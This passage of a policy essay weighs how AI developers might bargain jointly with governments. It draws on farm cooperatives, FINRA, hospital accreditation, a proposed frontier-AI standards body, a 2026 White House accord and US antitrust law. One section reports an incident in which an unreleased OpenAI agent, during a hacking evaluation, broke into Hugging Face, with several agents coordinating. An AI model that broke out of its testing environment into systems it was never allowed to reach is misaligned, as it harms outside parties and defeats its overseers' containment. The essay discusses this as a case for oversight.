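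In 1974 the Michigan Agricultural Cooperative Marketing Association negotiated contracts for the state's asparagus. Two growers who would be bound by the contracts sued, along with an association of processors. The case reached the US Supreme Court as *Michigan Canners and Freezers* (1984). The judgment is available on FindLaw.

The Court had to decide whether Michigan's law conflicted with the federal Agricultural Fair Practices Act of 1967. Federal law pre-empts, or overrides, a state law that obstructs what Congress set out to do. The 1967 Act began as a bill to stop processors from punishing growers who joined associations. At the hearings, some growers said they could earn more by selling independently, and processors warned that associations might become monopolies. Congress responded by protecting growers from associations as well as processors. The final Act forbids "handlers" from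 coercing a grower into joining an association or signing its marketing contract, and it defines handlers to include associations.

Michigan's supreme court had upheld the state law because it believed the federal Act dealt only with misconduct by processors. The US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, as the Justice Department's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Appellants* had urged. Under the state law, an accredited association could hold growers to contracts without their consent, charge them fees and keep them from selling their own crop. Growers who had not joined therefore carried the burdens of membership, even though Congress had let each grower choose whether to join.

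The judgment rested on what Congress had decided about farming, so Congress could still allow exclusive representation in another industry. Michigan's associations could also still bargain for growers who joined voluntarily. Thirty years later, the association's apple division represented about 62% of the state's growers and negotiated with nine of its 12 processors, according to Fruit Growers News' *MACMA does more than negotiate processing prices* (2014).

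Members paid the apple division 2% of their sales. A grower who sold $200,000 worth of apples could save $4,000 by not joining, and many growers who supported the division's work stayed out. "It's easy to stand under the umbrella when somebody else is holding it," its manager told Fruit Growers News. The division has survived this free riding, but no figures show whether it would have won higher prices if it could still bind everyone.

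According to a presentation published by the Farm Foundation, 17 of 20 active farm bargaining associations were in states with bargaining laws, but this may be because well-organised growers were better at getting such laws passed.

### Whether anyone must negotiate with AI developers

No government, customer or supplier appears to have a duty to bargain with an association of AI developers, because the labour law protects workers and the farm laws protect growers. The Frontier Model Forum is tolerated rather than formally recognised, and even that depends on how competition authorities view its members' joint activities.

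The Forum can also comment on proposed regulations, which American agencies must generally publish. The agencies must also generally respond to criticism. But everyone else has the same right to comment, and it doesn't usually cover voluntary guidance, such as the draft on misuse that the Forum commented on in 2024. In a procedure called negotiated rulemaking, an American agency invites affected groups to help it draft a rule. The agency decides whether to start the talks, and the groups cannot challenge a refusal in court.

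Officials often invite developers to meetings. The companies that signed the White House accord, for example, met officials again in December 2026. But if officials cancelled the next meeting, the companies would have no legal complaint, whereas a certified union can get a court to order its employer to bargain, though the process is slow.

If the Commerce Department had owed the Forum a duty to bargain like the one employers owe unions, it would have had to negotiate before imposing the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic, and Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 on sale in the meantime. Even one of the strongest developers would have benefited from that. But a government would resist such a duty, because officials who believe a model is dangerous will not want to leave it on the market while they bargain. Any duty would therefore probably have an exception for emergencies, and officials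 could describe many situations as emergencies.

A duty to bargain over routine matters, such as the length of reviews or the format of test reports, is more plausible. Congress would have to decide which companies the body spoke for. If the law counted smaller companies, the leading developers might easily account for more than half of frontier model use but less than half of the companies, and so fail a double test like Michigan's. Officials might prefer a broad group anyway. DiNardo and Lee note that employers usually argue for larger and more varied bargaining units than unions want, and members with little in common find it harder to hold out together.

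A government could also recognise a testing body without being legally required to. Employers sometimes recognise unions voluntarily, and DiNardo and Lee suggest that in such cases the two sides probably disagreed little beforehand. Good terms after voluntary recognition would therefore be weak evidence that recognition produced them.

### How recognition restrains a group

Governments have their own reasons to recognise bargaining groups. The D.C. Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, quoted the Supreme Court's view that American labour law aims for "industrial peace and stability". An employer that must deal with a certified union also gets a partner with legal duties. The union must itself bargain in good faith and may not refuse to sign an agreement it has reached, according to the NLRB's *Collective bargaining*. It must also represent everyone in the unit fairly, including non-members,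 as CalChamber's *Exclusive bargaining representative* explains.

Michigan put accredited associations under closer control. Each member has one vote, and all elections are by secret ballot. The state can review fees if 15% of the affected growers ask it to. An association must file an annual report and send the state a copy of every contract, and it can lose its accreditation if enough growers oppose it. Arbitration restrains an association most, because once the season has begun, growers must deliver their crop while the arbitrators decide.

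A similar law for AI could require a recognised testing body to admit any qualified developer, open its accounts and keep supplying test results during a dispute. Much of this would benefit the public, which has reason to worry about a few powerful companies bargaining over safety in private. The body could no longer threaten to withhold tests, but that threat always had little effect on a government that could make testing compulsory. Most developers would probably gain more from a guaranteed hearing before officials changed the rules than they would lose by giving up the threat.

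The strongest developer would give up more than the others if recognition were exclusive, because it would have one vote among many and might have to accept worse terms than it could have negotiated alone. The growers who told Congress that they could earn more by selling independently were in the same position. The developer would have less reason to object to the arrangement Michigan's apple growers ended up with, in which the association bargains only for those who choose to join.

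## When a government lets an industry body set or run the tests

Governments sometimes go beyond negotiating with an industry body and let it do part of their work. Delegated authority is power that a state lends to an outside organisation, so that the organisation's rules or decisions have legal effect. AI developers would benefit far more from this than from meetings with officials, because a model that passed their own body's tests might need no further government review.

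### How a state lends its authority

A government can accept the body's judgment in place of its own, as when a hospital that passes a private inspection qualifies for public money. It can make membership compulsory, so that a company the body expels has to stop doing business. It can also review and approve the body's rules before they take effect, which makes a private code close to regulation. Many arrangements combine these powers.

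A government that relies on an industry body may lose the ability to run tests without it, which would weaken the government's bargaining position. Suppose a testing programme is worth 100 in total to a government and a group of developers. If talks fail, the government can use its own testers and get 50, while the developers get nothing. Nash's rule then gives the government 75 and the developers 25. Now suppose the government relies on the body for several years and lets its own testers go. Without the body it would get only 10, so the split becomes 55 to 45, and the developers gain 20 without making any threats.

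When a government relies on an industry body for testing, AI developers gain from that reliance only if the body acts on their behalf. If the body is truly independent, the government relies on it rather than on the developers.

### FINRA and American brokers

FINRA, the developers' model for their own body, writes and enforces rules for American brokers, monitors daily trading for manipulation and insider dealing, licenses securities professionals and resolves disputes. It is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains.

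FINRA's authority goes back to 1938, when Congress allowed securities dealers to form associations under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock market. A firm that sells securities to the public generally has to belong to FINRA, so expulsion usually puts it out of business. The SEC approves most of FINRA's rules, can change them and hears appeals against its penalties. People from outside the industry hold more seats on FINRA's board than people from within.

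These powers have not kept all dishonest brokers out. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that 7% of American financial advisers had misconduct on their records. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another in the industry within a year. FINRA deserves some credit for making this count possible by publishing brokers' disciplinary histories.

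FINRA also missed Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar fraud. Its own 2009 review found that its predecessor had received credible warnings from at least five sources. The SEC, which supervises FINRA, had received warnings too and didn't make up for the failure.

Investment advisers, who manage clients' money for a fee, offer a rough comparison because they answer directly to the SEC or to the states. The SEC staff's *Study on Enhancing Investment Adviser Examinations* (2011) reported that the agency had examined only 9% of registered advisers in the previous financial year, and suggested a self-regulatory organisation as one remedy. Advisers' associations opposed a 2012 bill in Congress to create one, partly because of the cost. They evidently didn't expect their own body to be more lenient. An industry that pays for enough inspectors may face stricter oversight than it would from a government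 with too few.

American courts also limit how much power a private body can hold. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a broker through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court reasoned that a private organisation may help a government agency but must stay under its control. A body that could keep AI models off the American market would probably need similar supervision, so developers would still have to deal with a federal agency.

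### The Joint Commission and American hospitals

Medical and hospital associations founded the Joint Commission in 1951 to inspect hospitals and accredit those that met its standards. In 1965 Congress created Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, and specified in the law that hospitals accredited by the commission would count as meeting most of the conditions for Medicare payments.

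A hospital can have a state agency inspect it instead of the Joint Commission, and a hospital that loses its accreditation can still qualify through the state. Hospitals that choose the Joint Commission pay it for their inspections, so its income depends on the organisations it judges.

The government checks the commission's work by sending state inspectors to a sample of accredited hospitals. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, compared the two sets of results for 500 hospitals (*CMS Needs Additional Authority to Adequately Oversee Patient Safety in Hospitals*, 2004). State inspectors found serious deficiencies at 157 of them, and the commission had missed serious deficiencies at 123 of those (78%).

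Medicare officials could do little about this because Congress had granted the commission a status that they could not withdraw. Congress ended that special status in 2008. The commission now needs the Medicare agency's approval, as its rivals do, and must reapply when it expires. For more than 40 years, the commission had an unusually strong position against the agency that supervised it, but there is no sign that it used this position to bargain for hospitals.

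Patients do about equally well at US hospitals inspected by private accreditors and at those inspected by state agencies. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals, most of them accredited by the Joint Commission, with 1,063 inspected by state agencies. Among patients with common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at the others, a difference that did not meet the researchers' preset threshold for statistical significance. Death rates after surgery were the same, and accredited hospitals had slightly fewer readmissions. Because hospitals choose their inspector, the comparison can't isolate the effect of accreditation, but it gives no reason to think that private inspection is much better or worse than public inspection.

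The hospital model appeals to a leading AI developer because one inspection satisfies an authority the developer cannot avoid. A developer that now faces several sets of testers would save time if they all accepted one report. Even Google cannot arrange this alone, because no government is likely to accept a company's word about its own model.

### Hassabis's proposal

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, head of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, called for an American body to test frontier models before release. The proposal came about a month after the export controls on Anthropic showed how abruptly the government could take a model off the market.

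Developers would provide most of the body's funding. Hassabis argued that it would need a lot of money to hire leading specialists and run large tests, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The board running it would have a majority of independent members, along with representatives of industry, government and open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use. The body would test for hacking ability, biological risks and deception, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would help with tests that bear on national security.

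At first, developers would voluntarily share models with the body up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models from any country would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Start-ups and academic systems below the frontier would be exempt. Access to the American market was the only reason Hassabis gave for foreign companies to comply, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action*.

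Within a day, the chief executives of Microsoft and OpenAI had supported the idea, and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI had called it a good starting point. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted something stronger. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares his plan to the Federal Aviation Administration because it would let a federal regulator block a release from the first day. Developers might advise that regulator, but they would have no delegated power to bargain with.

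The SEC would oversee Hassabis's version of the body, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026). Fortune described the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations. That is slightly too strong, since the federal regulator of futures markets supervises a similar body, the National Futures Association. Neither agency has particular expertise in judging whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and giving the job to an agency that does would probably require a new law.

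### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July, a week after Hassabis's proposal, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source AI. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the breach began during an OpenAI evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced hacking, and that it involved a model OpenAI had not released. OpenAI later explained how several agents had coordinated during the incident, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

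The incident strengthened the case for outside oversight but also exposed a gap in Hassabis's plan. A review in the last 30 days before release would probably have come too late, because the harm happened while the developer was still testing the model. A joint body would also need rules on how developers contain dangerous models during their own tests, and if it ran such tests itself, it could cause a similar breach.

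Two bills introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure define incidents differently. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would make companies report serious incidents, but only those that occur outside structured testing and involve systems offered to others, so the Hugging Face breach might not count. The FRONTIER Act's definition is broader. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, it would cover any loss of control over a model, even if nobody was harmed.

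### The stalled White House draft

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a body with federal oversight. The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order to create one, but the plan stalled. Stan reports that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese business news site's summary of reporting by The Information, attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Both accounts may be true, since officials who disliked the draft would have welcomed Zuckerberg and Huang's support.

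The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government got more involved. The companies had asked for a body whose verdicts would have federal backing, so permission to organise one without it was a poor substitute.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The companies' tentative name for their body is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would have four main tasks, according to 李:

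- supporting outside tests of models before release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spelling out how developers should carry out the voluntary safety promises they have already made
- certifying independent auditors

Certifying auditors could be the most powerful of these. If governments and insurers accepted only certified auditors, the authority would influence every audit without running any tests itself. It could also refuse to certify strict auditors in order to protect developers.

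The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, already does some of this work. Some members of the group doubted that CAISI had the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to add more of their own, but they hadn't settled how to divide the work. The group also had not decided who could join. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to face the first round of evaluations, though their models could come under the standards later if they crossed a threshold of ability that the authority would set. No one had set out what the authority could do to a company that broke its rules.

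The group had considered several people for chief executive or chair: Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; and David Friedberg, an investor. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, whom 李 describes as an OpenAI Foundation board member and a CAISI adviser. The group had not yet approached some of them. The list suggests that the companies wanted someone politicians of both parties would trust, which matters more when the body has no legal powers.

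The authority does not appear to have launched by early December 2026. Online summaries conflict on this, but The Information, which broke the story in September, reported only that the companies hoped to start by the end of the year or early in 2027. None of the three companies appears to have announced its launch since. The White House statement on their 3 December meeting with officials, as CNA reported it, covers plans for auditors in some detail but does not mention the authority.

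### The White House accord

On 29 September, five days after The Information's report, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" was the administration's new official term for AI.

Amodei signed for Anthropic, Musk for SpaceXAI, Zuckerberg for Meta and Huang for Nvidia. The other two signatories were Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) names Sam Altman as OpenAI's signatory, but Hindustan Times and Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* list Brockman. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir attended without signing.

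The accord starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". It then lists four layers of controls and audits, which Republic World quotes almost in full. In the first, each company is to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The monitoring covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the company must ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". That clause fits the Hugging Face incident. The other three layers are an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives reports from both.

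The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that it does not establish a common auditor or a single method of testing. Each company can therefore hire its own auditor to check controls that the company designed.

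The accord involves none of the three kinds of delegation. The government doesn't promise to accept the auditors' verdicts, no agency approves the standards, and companies can stay out, as Microsoft and Amazon did. The accord is closer to a set of parallel promises than to a self-regulatory organisation.

At a meeting on 3 December the companies and the administration's task force added dates. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to CNA (2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), so a company could meet every deadline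 before anyone outside it had reached a conclusion about its models.

### Who would test under new laws

Before the companies' own body starts work, Congress may decide how much to delegate. Three bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, but they differ on who would do the testing.

| Bill | Who would test | When the government could stop a model | Stage in early December 2026 |
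|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations that the government licenses | When a developer's actions pose an "imminent catastrophic risk", in the July version | Introduced in July; one sponsor has since revised it |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Before release, by withholding approval | Introduced in December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | When a model seems unacceptably dangerous | Discussion draft |

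Of the three, the FRONTIER Act leaves the most to private testers. The original bill, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would have a new under secretary of commerce license organisations to assess developers' practices, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Hashim and colleagues report that the bill has no binding federal safety standards. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for this approach, expects competition between licensed testers to improve their methods. If developers choose their own testers, competition could also favour the most lenient one, so the government's power to revoke a licence is very important.

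The MONITOR Act would also rely on outside organisations, but it would require a licence for each advanced model. Developers would then depend on a favourable report to bring a model to market, which would make a testing body's approval more valuable and increase the temptation to influence it.

Under the SAFE AI Act, government staff would test models against government standards, so a joint body could do little except advise. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models improve. Most of these measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost at once. During those 18 months, officials might well have to rely on private testers.

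A developer-owned body could struggle to get a licence under either of the other two bills, because lawmakers want the testers to be independent. The FRONTIER Act would have the GAO report every year on whether auditors have stayed independent of the companies they audit. The Standards Authority might do better to write methods for licensed testers to use. That would give it less control over individual results but possibly more influence over the whole market.

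State law on frontier AI is already ahead of Congress. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Illinois is also the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. These audits rely on private inspectors, so the Illinois law creates demand for the inspection services that the Standards Authority hopes to certify.

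Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the original FRONTIER Act would have replaced such state laws with federal ones. In November Trahan proposed to keep state laws that give more protection, and none of the three bills would now override stronger state rules. A single national rulebook would benefit every large developer, so it is a natural aim for joint bargaining, but developers seem further from getting one than they were in July.

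### What each side obtained

The events of May 2026 give some idea of what a powerful executive could get alone, which helps in judging what the companies gained together. An early draft of the June executive order gave the government up to 90 days to review a new model. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026), drawing on Semafor's reporting, Musk, Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks each telephoned Trump shortly before the planned signing and argued that a long review would slow American companies in their race with China. Trump cancelled the signing, and the final order allowed up to 30 days. Industry executives had wanted about two weeks.

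A few well-connected people got the review cut by 60 days with no joint body behind them, even though OpenAI, a leading developer, had supported the original order. They were not quite acting alone, since they made the same argument within hours of one another and had allies in the White House. Their argument seems to have worked, because Trump said at the time that the order might make American companies lose their lead over China, according to KIOS's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The cut was a bigger change in terms than any that a developers' group is known to have won.

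Google, OpenAI and Anthropic fared worse when they worked together on a federally supervised body. If 李's account is right, two executives from outside the group were enough to stall it. The comparison is a little unfair to joint bargaining, because blocking a government plan is usually easier than getting one adopted. But it suggests that three strong companies can't count on getting their way while Meta and Nvidia disagree.

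The accord gave the companies public approval of self-regulation at a time when frightening incidents were increasing the pressure for laws. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as making self-regulation Washington's official response. However, Trump had dismissed fears of AI destroying the world as a "hoax" two weeks earlier and was very unlikely to impose strict rules, so any one of the six would probably have been just as free from regulation without signing.

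None of the signatories could have obtained a promise from its rivals by acting alone. A company that pays for audits and fixes problems before release risks losing customers to one that doesn't. Amodei had called for slower development on 12 September, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in whether Meta and SpaceXAI also bear the cost of safety checks. The accord gives each signatory some assurance that the others will. This joint gain is real but weak, because nobody can enforce the promises and the companies can choose auditors of very different strictness. The companies also gained it from one another, since the government gave its endorsement but dropped none of its demands.

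The companies did not get faster reviews, protection from state laws or any guarantee against another sudden export ban. The accord also did not include the antitrust waiver developers have sought.

Without a fight in Congress, the government got a promise of outside audits from Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives had resisted new rules. Officials and journalists can now check the companies against set dates. The government also kept its power to legislate and to use export controls. But the auditors will report to the companies' own boards, and the accord doesn't entitle officials to see the results. Illinois will also require audits from 2028, so the accord may only make the developers covered by its law pay for audits sooner.

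### Whether members would capture the body

Critics of self-regulation worry about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. This can happen without bribery. Developers would pay for the body, supply many of its experts and know more about their models than anyone else, and its staff might hope to work for a developer later. After a few years, everyone involved could come to see a test that no leading model fails as reasonable.

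Stan reports that Bill Gates and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, were among those who criticised self-regulation of AI in September 2026. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and politicians sometimes create a new institution to look as if they are dealing with a risk. Rival developers also fear that the large labs are forming a cartel.

Supporters reply that good design can limit capture. Hassabis proposed a mostly independent board and federal oversight for this reason. FINRA has both, and the FRONTIER Act would add annual checks on independence and the threat of losing a licence. The advisers resisted a self-regulatory organisation in 2012, which suggests that companies don't always expect to control such bodies.

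Having a second body repeat some of the tests is probably a better safeguard than an independent board, whose members depend on staff to tell them what is going wrong. The Joint Commission's failures came to light because someone else inspected the same hospitals and compared the results. CAISI could likewise retest a sample of the models that an industry body had passed, and publish how often the two disagreed. This would also reveal honest mistakes, which can be as dangerous as capture and which an independent board may make too.

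Governments delegate testing largely because they lack testers of their own. If the working group is right that CAISI has too few resources to test frontier models properly, it also has too few to check someone else's tests. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP that models are getting harder to oversee as they become more powerful. A government that wants to delegate safely therefore has to keep paying for some experts of its own. That would also protect its bargaining position, since it could manage without the industry body if the two stopped cooperating.

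These safeguards would make the body less useful to its members as a negotiator. A closely supervised, independent board has no reason to push for a shorter review of Google's next model, and it would lose credibility if it did. Brokers and hospitals lobby through separate trade associations, the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association and the American Hospital Association. AI developers could do the same, with the Standards Authority judging models and another organisation bargaining over how governments use the results. The Frontier Model Forum would be the obvious candidate for the bargaining role, but it would have to give up its policy against lobbying.

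## What competition law allows developers to do together

An association that bargained for AI developers would represent competing companies. Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) limits what competitors may agree to do, even when they mean well. The association may therefore be unable to use some of its strongest threats.

### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

The main American law on agreements between competitors is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court applies the law only to unreasonable restraints, as the law firm Holland & Knight explains in its guide to agreements on slowing AI development. A plaintiff must also prove that at least two separate parties agreed. A developer that decides alone to delay its model doesn't violate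 section 1, even if its rivals then do the same. Acting through an association offers little protection, because courts generally treat an association's rules as an agreement among its members.

The Justice Department can prosecute the worst violations as crimes. States and private parties can also sue, and private plaintiffs who win collect three times what they lost.

Courts condemn some agreements outright, or "per se", such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Competitors cannot defend such an agreement by showing that it did no harm or had a good purpose. Courts judge most other agreements case by case under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition, for instance by raising prices or making products worse. The defendants can then point to benefits for competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive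 agreement would have produced the same benefits. Plaintiffs seldom win under the rule of reason, so the outcome often depends on which test the court applies.

Safety is a weaker defence than one might expect under either test. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' society that had forbidden its members to compete on price argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already chosen competition, so defendants may not argue that competition itself is harmful. Developers could defend a shared safety test by arguing that it makes their products better or cheaper, but they could hardly defend an agreed delay by arguing that a race to release models is dangerous, even though that is the main reason anyone proposes a delay.

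### Where five joint activities fall

| Joint activity | Likely treatment | What would increase the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying for a law or rule | Protected, even if the law would hurt rivals | Using a boycott to put pressure on officials |
| Sharing test methods | Case by case, usually lawful | Revealing release dates or the abilities of unreleased models |
| Sharing threat information | Case by case, usually lawful | Adding prices, customers or business plans |
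| Refusing a rival a safety seal | Case by case in most circumstances | Biased tests, or an agreement not to deal with products that lack the seal |
| Agreeing to delay releases | Probably condemned outright | Having no wider joint project that needs the delay |

Developers that share a method of testing for biological weapons risks still compete on price, quality and timing, so sharing it restricts competition very little. Competition could suffer, though, if they also learned about each other's plans or products. If OpenAI helped to test an unreleased Google model, it could find out how capable the model was and roughly when it would be released, and might then feel less pressure to release its own quickly. A joint body could avoid this by having its own staff run the tests and giving each company only its own results until the models were on sale.

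A legal analysis on Mondaq compares threat information, such as reports of model weaknesses, malicious uses and incidents, to the technical warnings companies already exchange about cyberattacks. It treats discussions of release timing, training investment and the pace of innovation as riskier under competition law.

### Withholding a seal and packing a vote

A safety seal is informative only if the body that awards it refuses some products. The Supreme Court considered such a refusal in *Radiant Burners* (1961). The American Gas Association, whose members included gas utilities and makers of gas appliances, tested burners and gave a seal to those that passed. The company Radiant Burners submitted its burner twice, and it failed both times. The company alleged that its burner was safer and more efficient than approved ones, that competitors had influenced the tests, and that utilities refused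 to supply gas for burners without the seal. Lower courts dismissed the case, but the Supreme Court revived it because an agreement to deny gas to a product would shut it out of the market.

The Court relied mainly on the alleged refusal to supply gas and did not decide whether the tests were biased. An equivalent in AI would be an agreement among cloud companies not to run any model that lacked a seal. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell cloud computing and develop models, so they would have the means and a motive for such an agreement.

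Courts have since become more lenient towards groups that exclude a competitor. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), a purchasing cooperative had expelled an office-supply retailer without a hearing. The Supreme Court ruled that courts should not condemn such an expulsion outright unless the group has market power or controls something its rivals need to compete. Developers might not need a voluntary AI safety seal to compete at first, but they probably would if governments and insurers began to insist on it.

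*Allied Tube* (1988) shows how members can misuse a standard without refusing anyone a test. The National Fire Protection Association published a model electrical code that many states and cities adopted as law. The code allowed steel tubes for electrical wiring, and a manufacturer of plastic tubes asked the association to approve those too. Allied Tube, the largest American maker of the steel tubes, and other steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting. The recruits included employees, sales agents and the wife of a national sales director. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

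The steel companies argued that their campaign was protected lobbying because its real target was the governments that would adopt the code. The Supreme Court disagreed, since the association was a private body and many of its voters had a financial interest in the result. A jury had already put the plastic company's losses at $3.8 million, before damages were tripled.

The Court also said that private safety standards can benefit competition if they are based on expert judgment and the procedures for setting them prevent bias from members with a stake in the outcome. This is a legal reason for the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI to have independent directors and an appeals process, which would also stop the founding companies from using its standards to keep out a cheaper rival.

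### Agreeing to delay or refuse

An agreement to delay releases limits output, at least for a time. Holland & Knight doubt that any safety justification would save an agreement that a court saw as a bare limit on output. They say a court would take a very different view of a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable.

In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had used a joint research programme to delay equipment that reduced pollution. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing, so no court ruled on the claim. AI developers who agreed to a delay would be holding back a possible danger rather than a safety improvement, but section 1 of the Sherman Act gives courts little room to treat the two differently.

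A joint refusal to deal with a government is also very risky, as *Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) shows. In 1983, about 100 lawyers whom Washington, D.C., regularly paid to defend poor people agreed to take no new cases until the city raised their fees. The city soon raised them from $30 an hour for time in court and $20 for other work to $35 for both. The Supreme Court later ruled the boycott illegal per se, even though the fees had been low and better pay might have improved the clients' defence.

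The lawyers' success fits the theory of substitutes, because the city could have replaced any one of them but could not run its courts if they all stopped working. Together they won more than even the best of them could have won alone, but they did it by making a threat that the law forbids. Developers that agreed to sell no models to the American government until it shortened its reviews would be doing much the same thing.

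An agreement to refuse safety testing is harder to classify, because section 1 deals with trade and developers usually give testers access for free. But if members also agreed to hold back their models until officials offered better terms, they would be limiting output. A court might also ask whether the refusal was meant to protect prices or sales.

Section 1 also limits threats against suppliers and customers. A testing body that keeps a list of preferred auditors would be fairly safe if it chose them for quality, and companies can often lawfully buy through a group. But frontier developers may buy most frontier audits, and a joint refusal to pay more than a certain fee would look like the agreement the Supreme Court condemned in 1948, in which sugar refiners fixed the price they paid beet growers. Agreements on other terms of sale can also count as price-fixing. In *Catalano* (1980), the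 Court treated an agreement among beer wholesalers to stop selling on credit as price-fixing, so developers would take a risk if they all agreed to offer customers the same cap on liability.

### Asking the government together

Competitors have much more freedom when they lobby. In the early 1950s, American railroads paid for a publicity campaign against long-distance truckers, partly to get laws that would restrict heavy trucks. The truckers sued. In *Noerr* (1961), the Supreme Court ruled that the Sherman Act doesn't apply to joint attempts to influence laws, even if the companies want to hurt their competitors. *Pennington* (1965) extended the protection to lobbying executive officials. In that case, large coal companies and a union had asked the labour secretary for a minimum wage that smaller mines would struggle to pay. Lawyers call the combined rule the Noerr-Pennington doctrine.

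Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore jointly ask Congress for a 20-day limit on government reviews, for a national law in place of state ones, or for strict rules that small developers would find expensive. The rule does not protect sham petitions, such as baseless lawsuits that a company files only to burden a rival. When a law raises prices, the government has caused the harm, but the Washington lawyers restrained trade themselves, through a boycott, before the city had decided anything, so the rule didn't protect them either.

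Encouragement from officials does not make an agreement lawful. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies that had jointly propped up the price of petrol argued that federal officials had known about and approved their scheme. The Supreme Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity. The White House told the three AI companies to settle standards among themselves, and President Trump signed the September accord, but neither would protect an agreement to slow down.

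Government supervision can protect competitors from antitrust liability. In *Gordon* (1975), the Supreme Court let members of the New York Stock Exchange fix their commissions because Congress had given the SEC power to oversee them. The federally supervised body that the three companies first wanted might have had similar protection if Congress had created it by law. A private standards body has no such supervisor, so its members have to be more careful about what they decide together.

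### Why workers and farmers may bargain jointly

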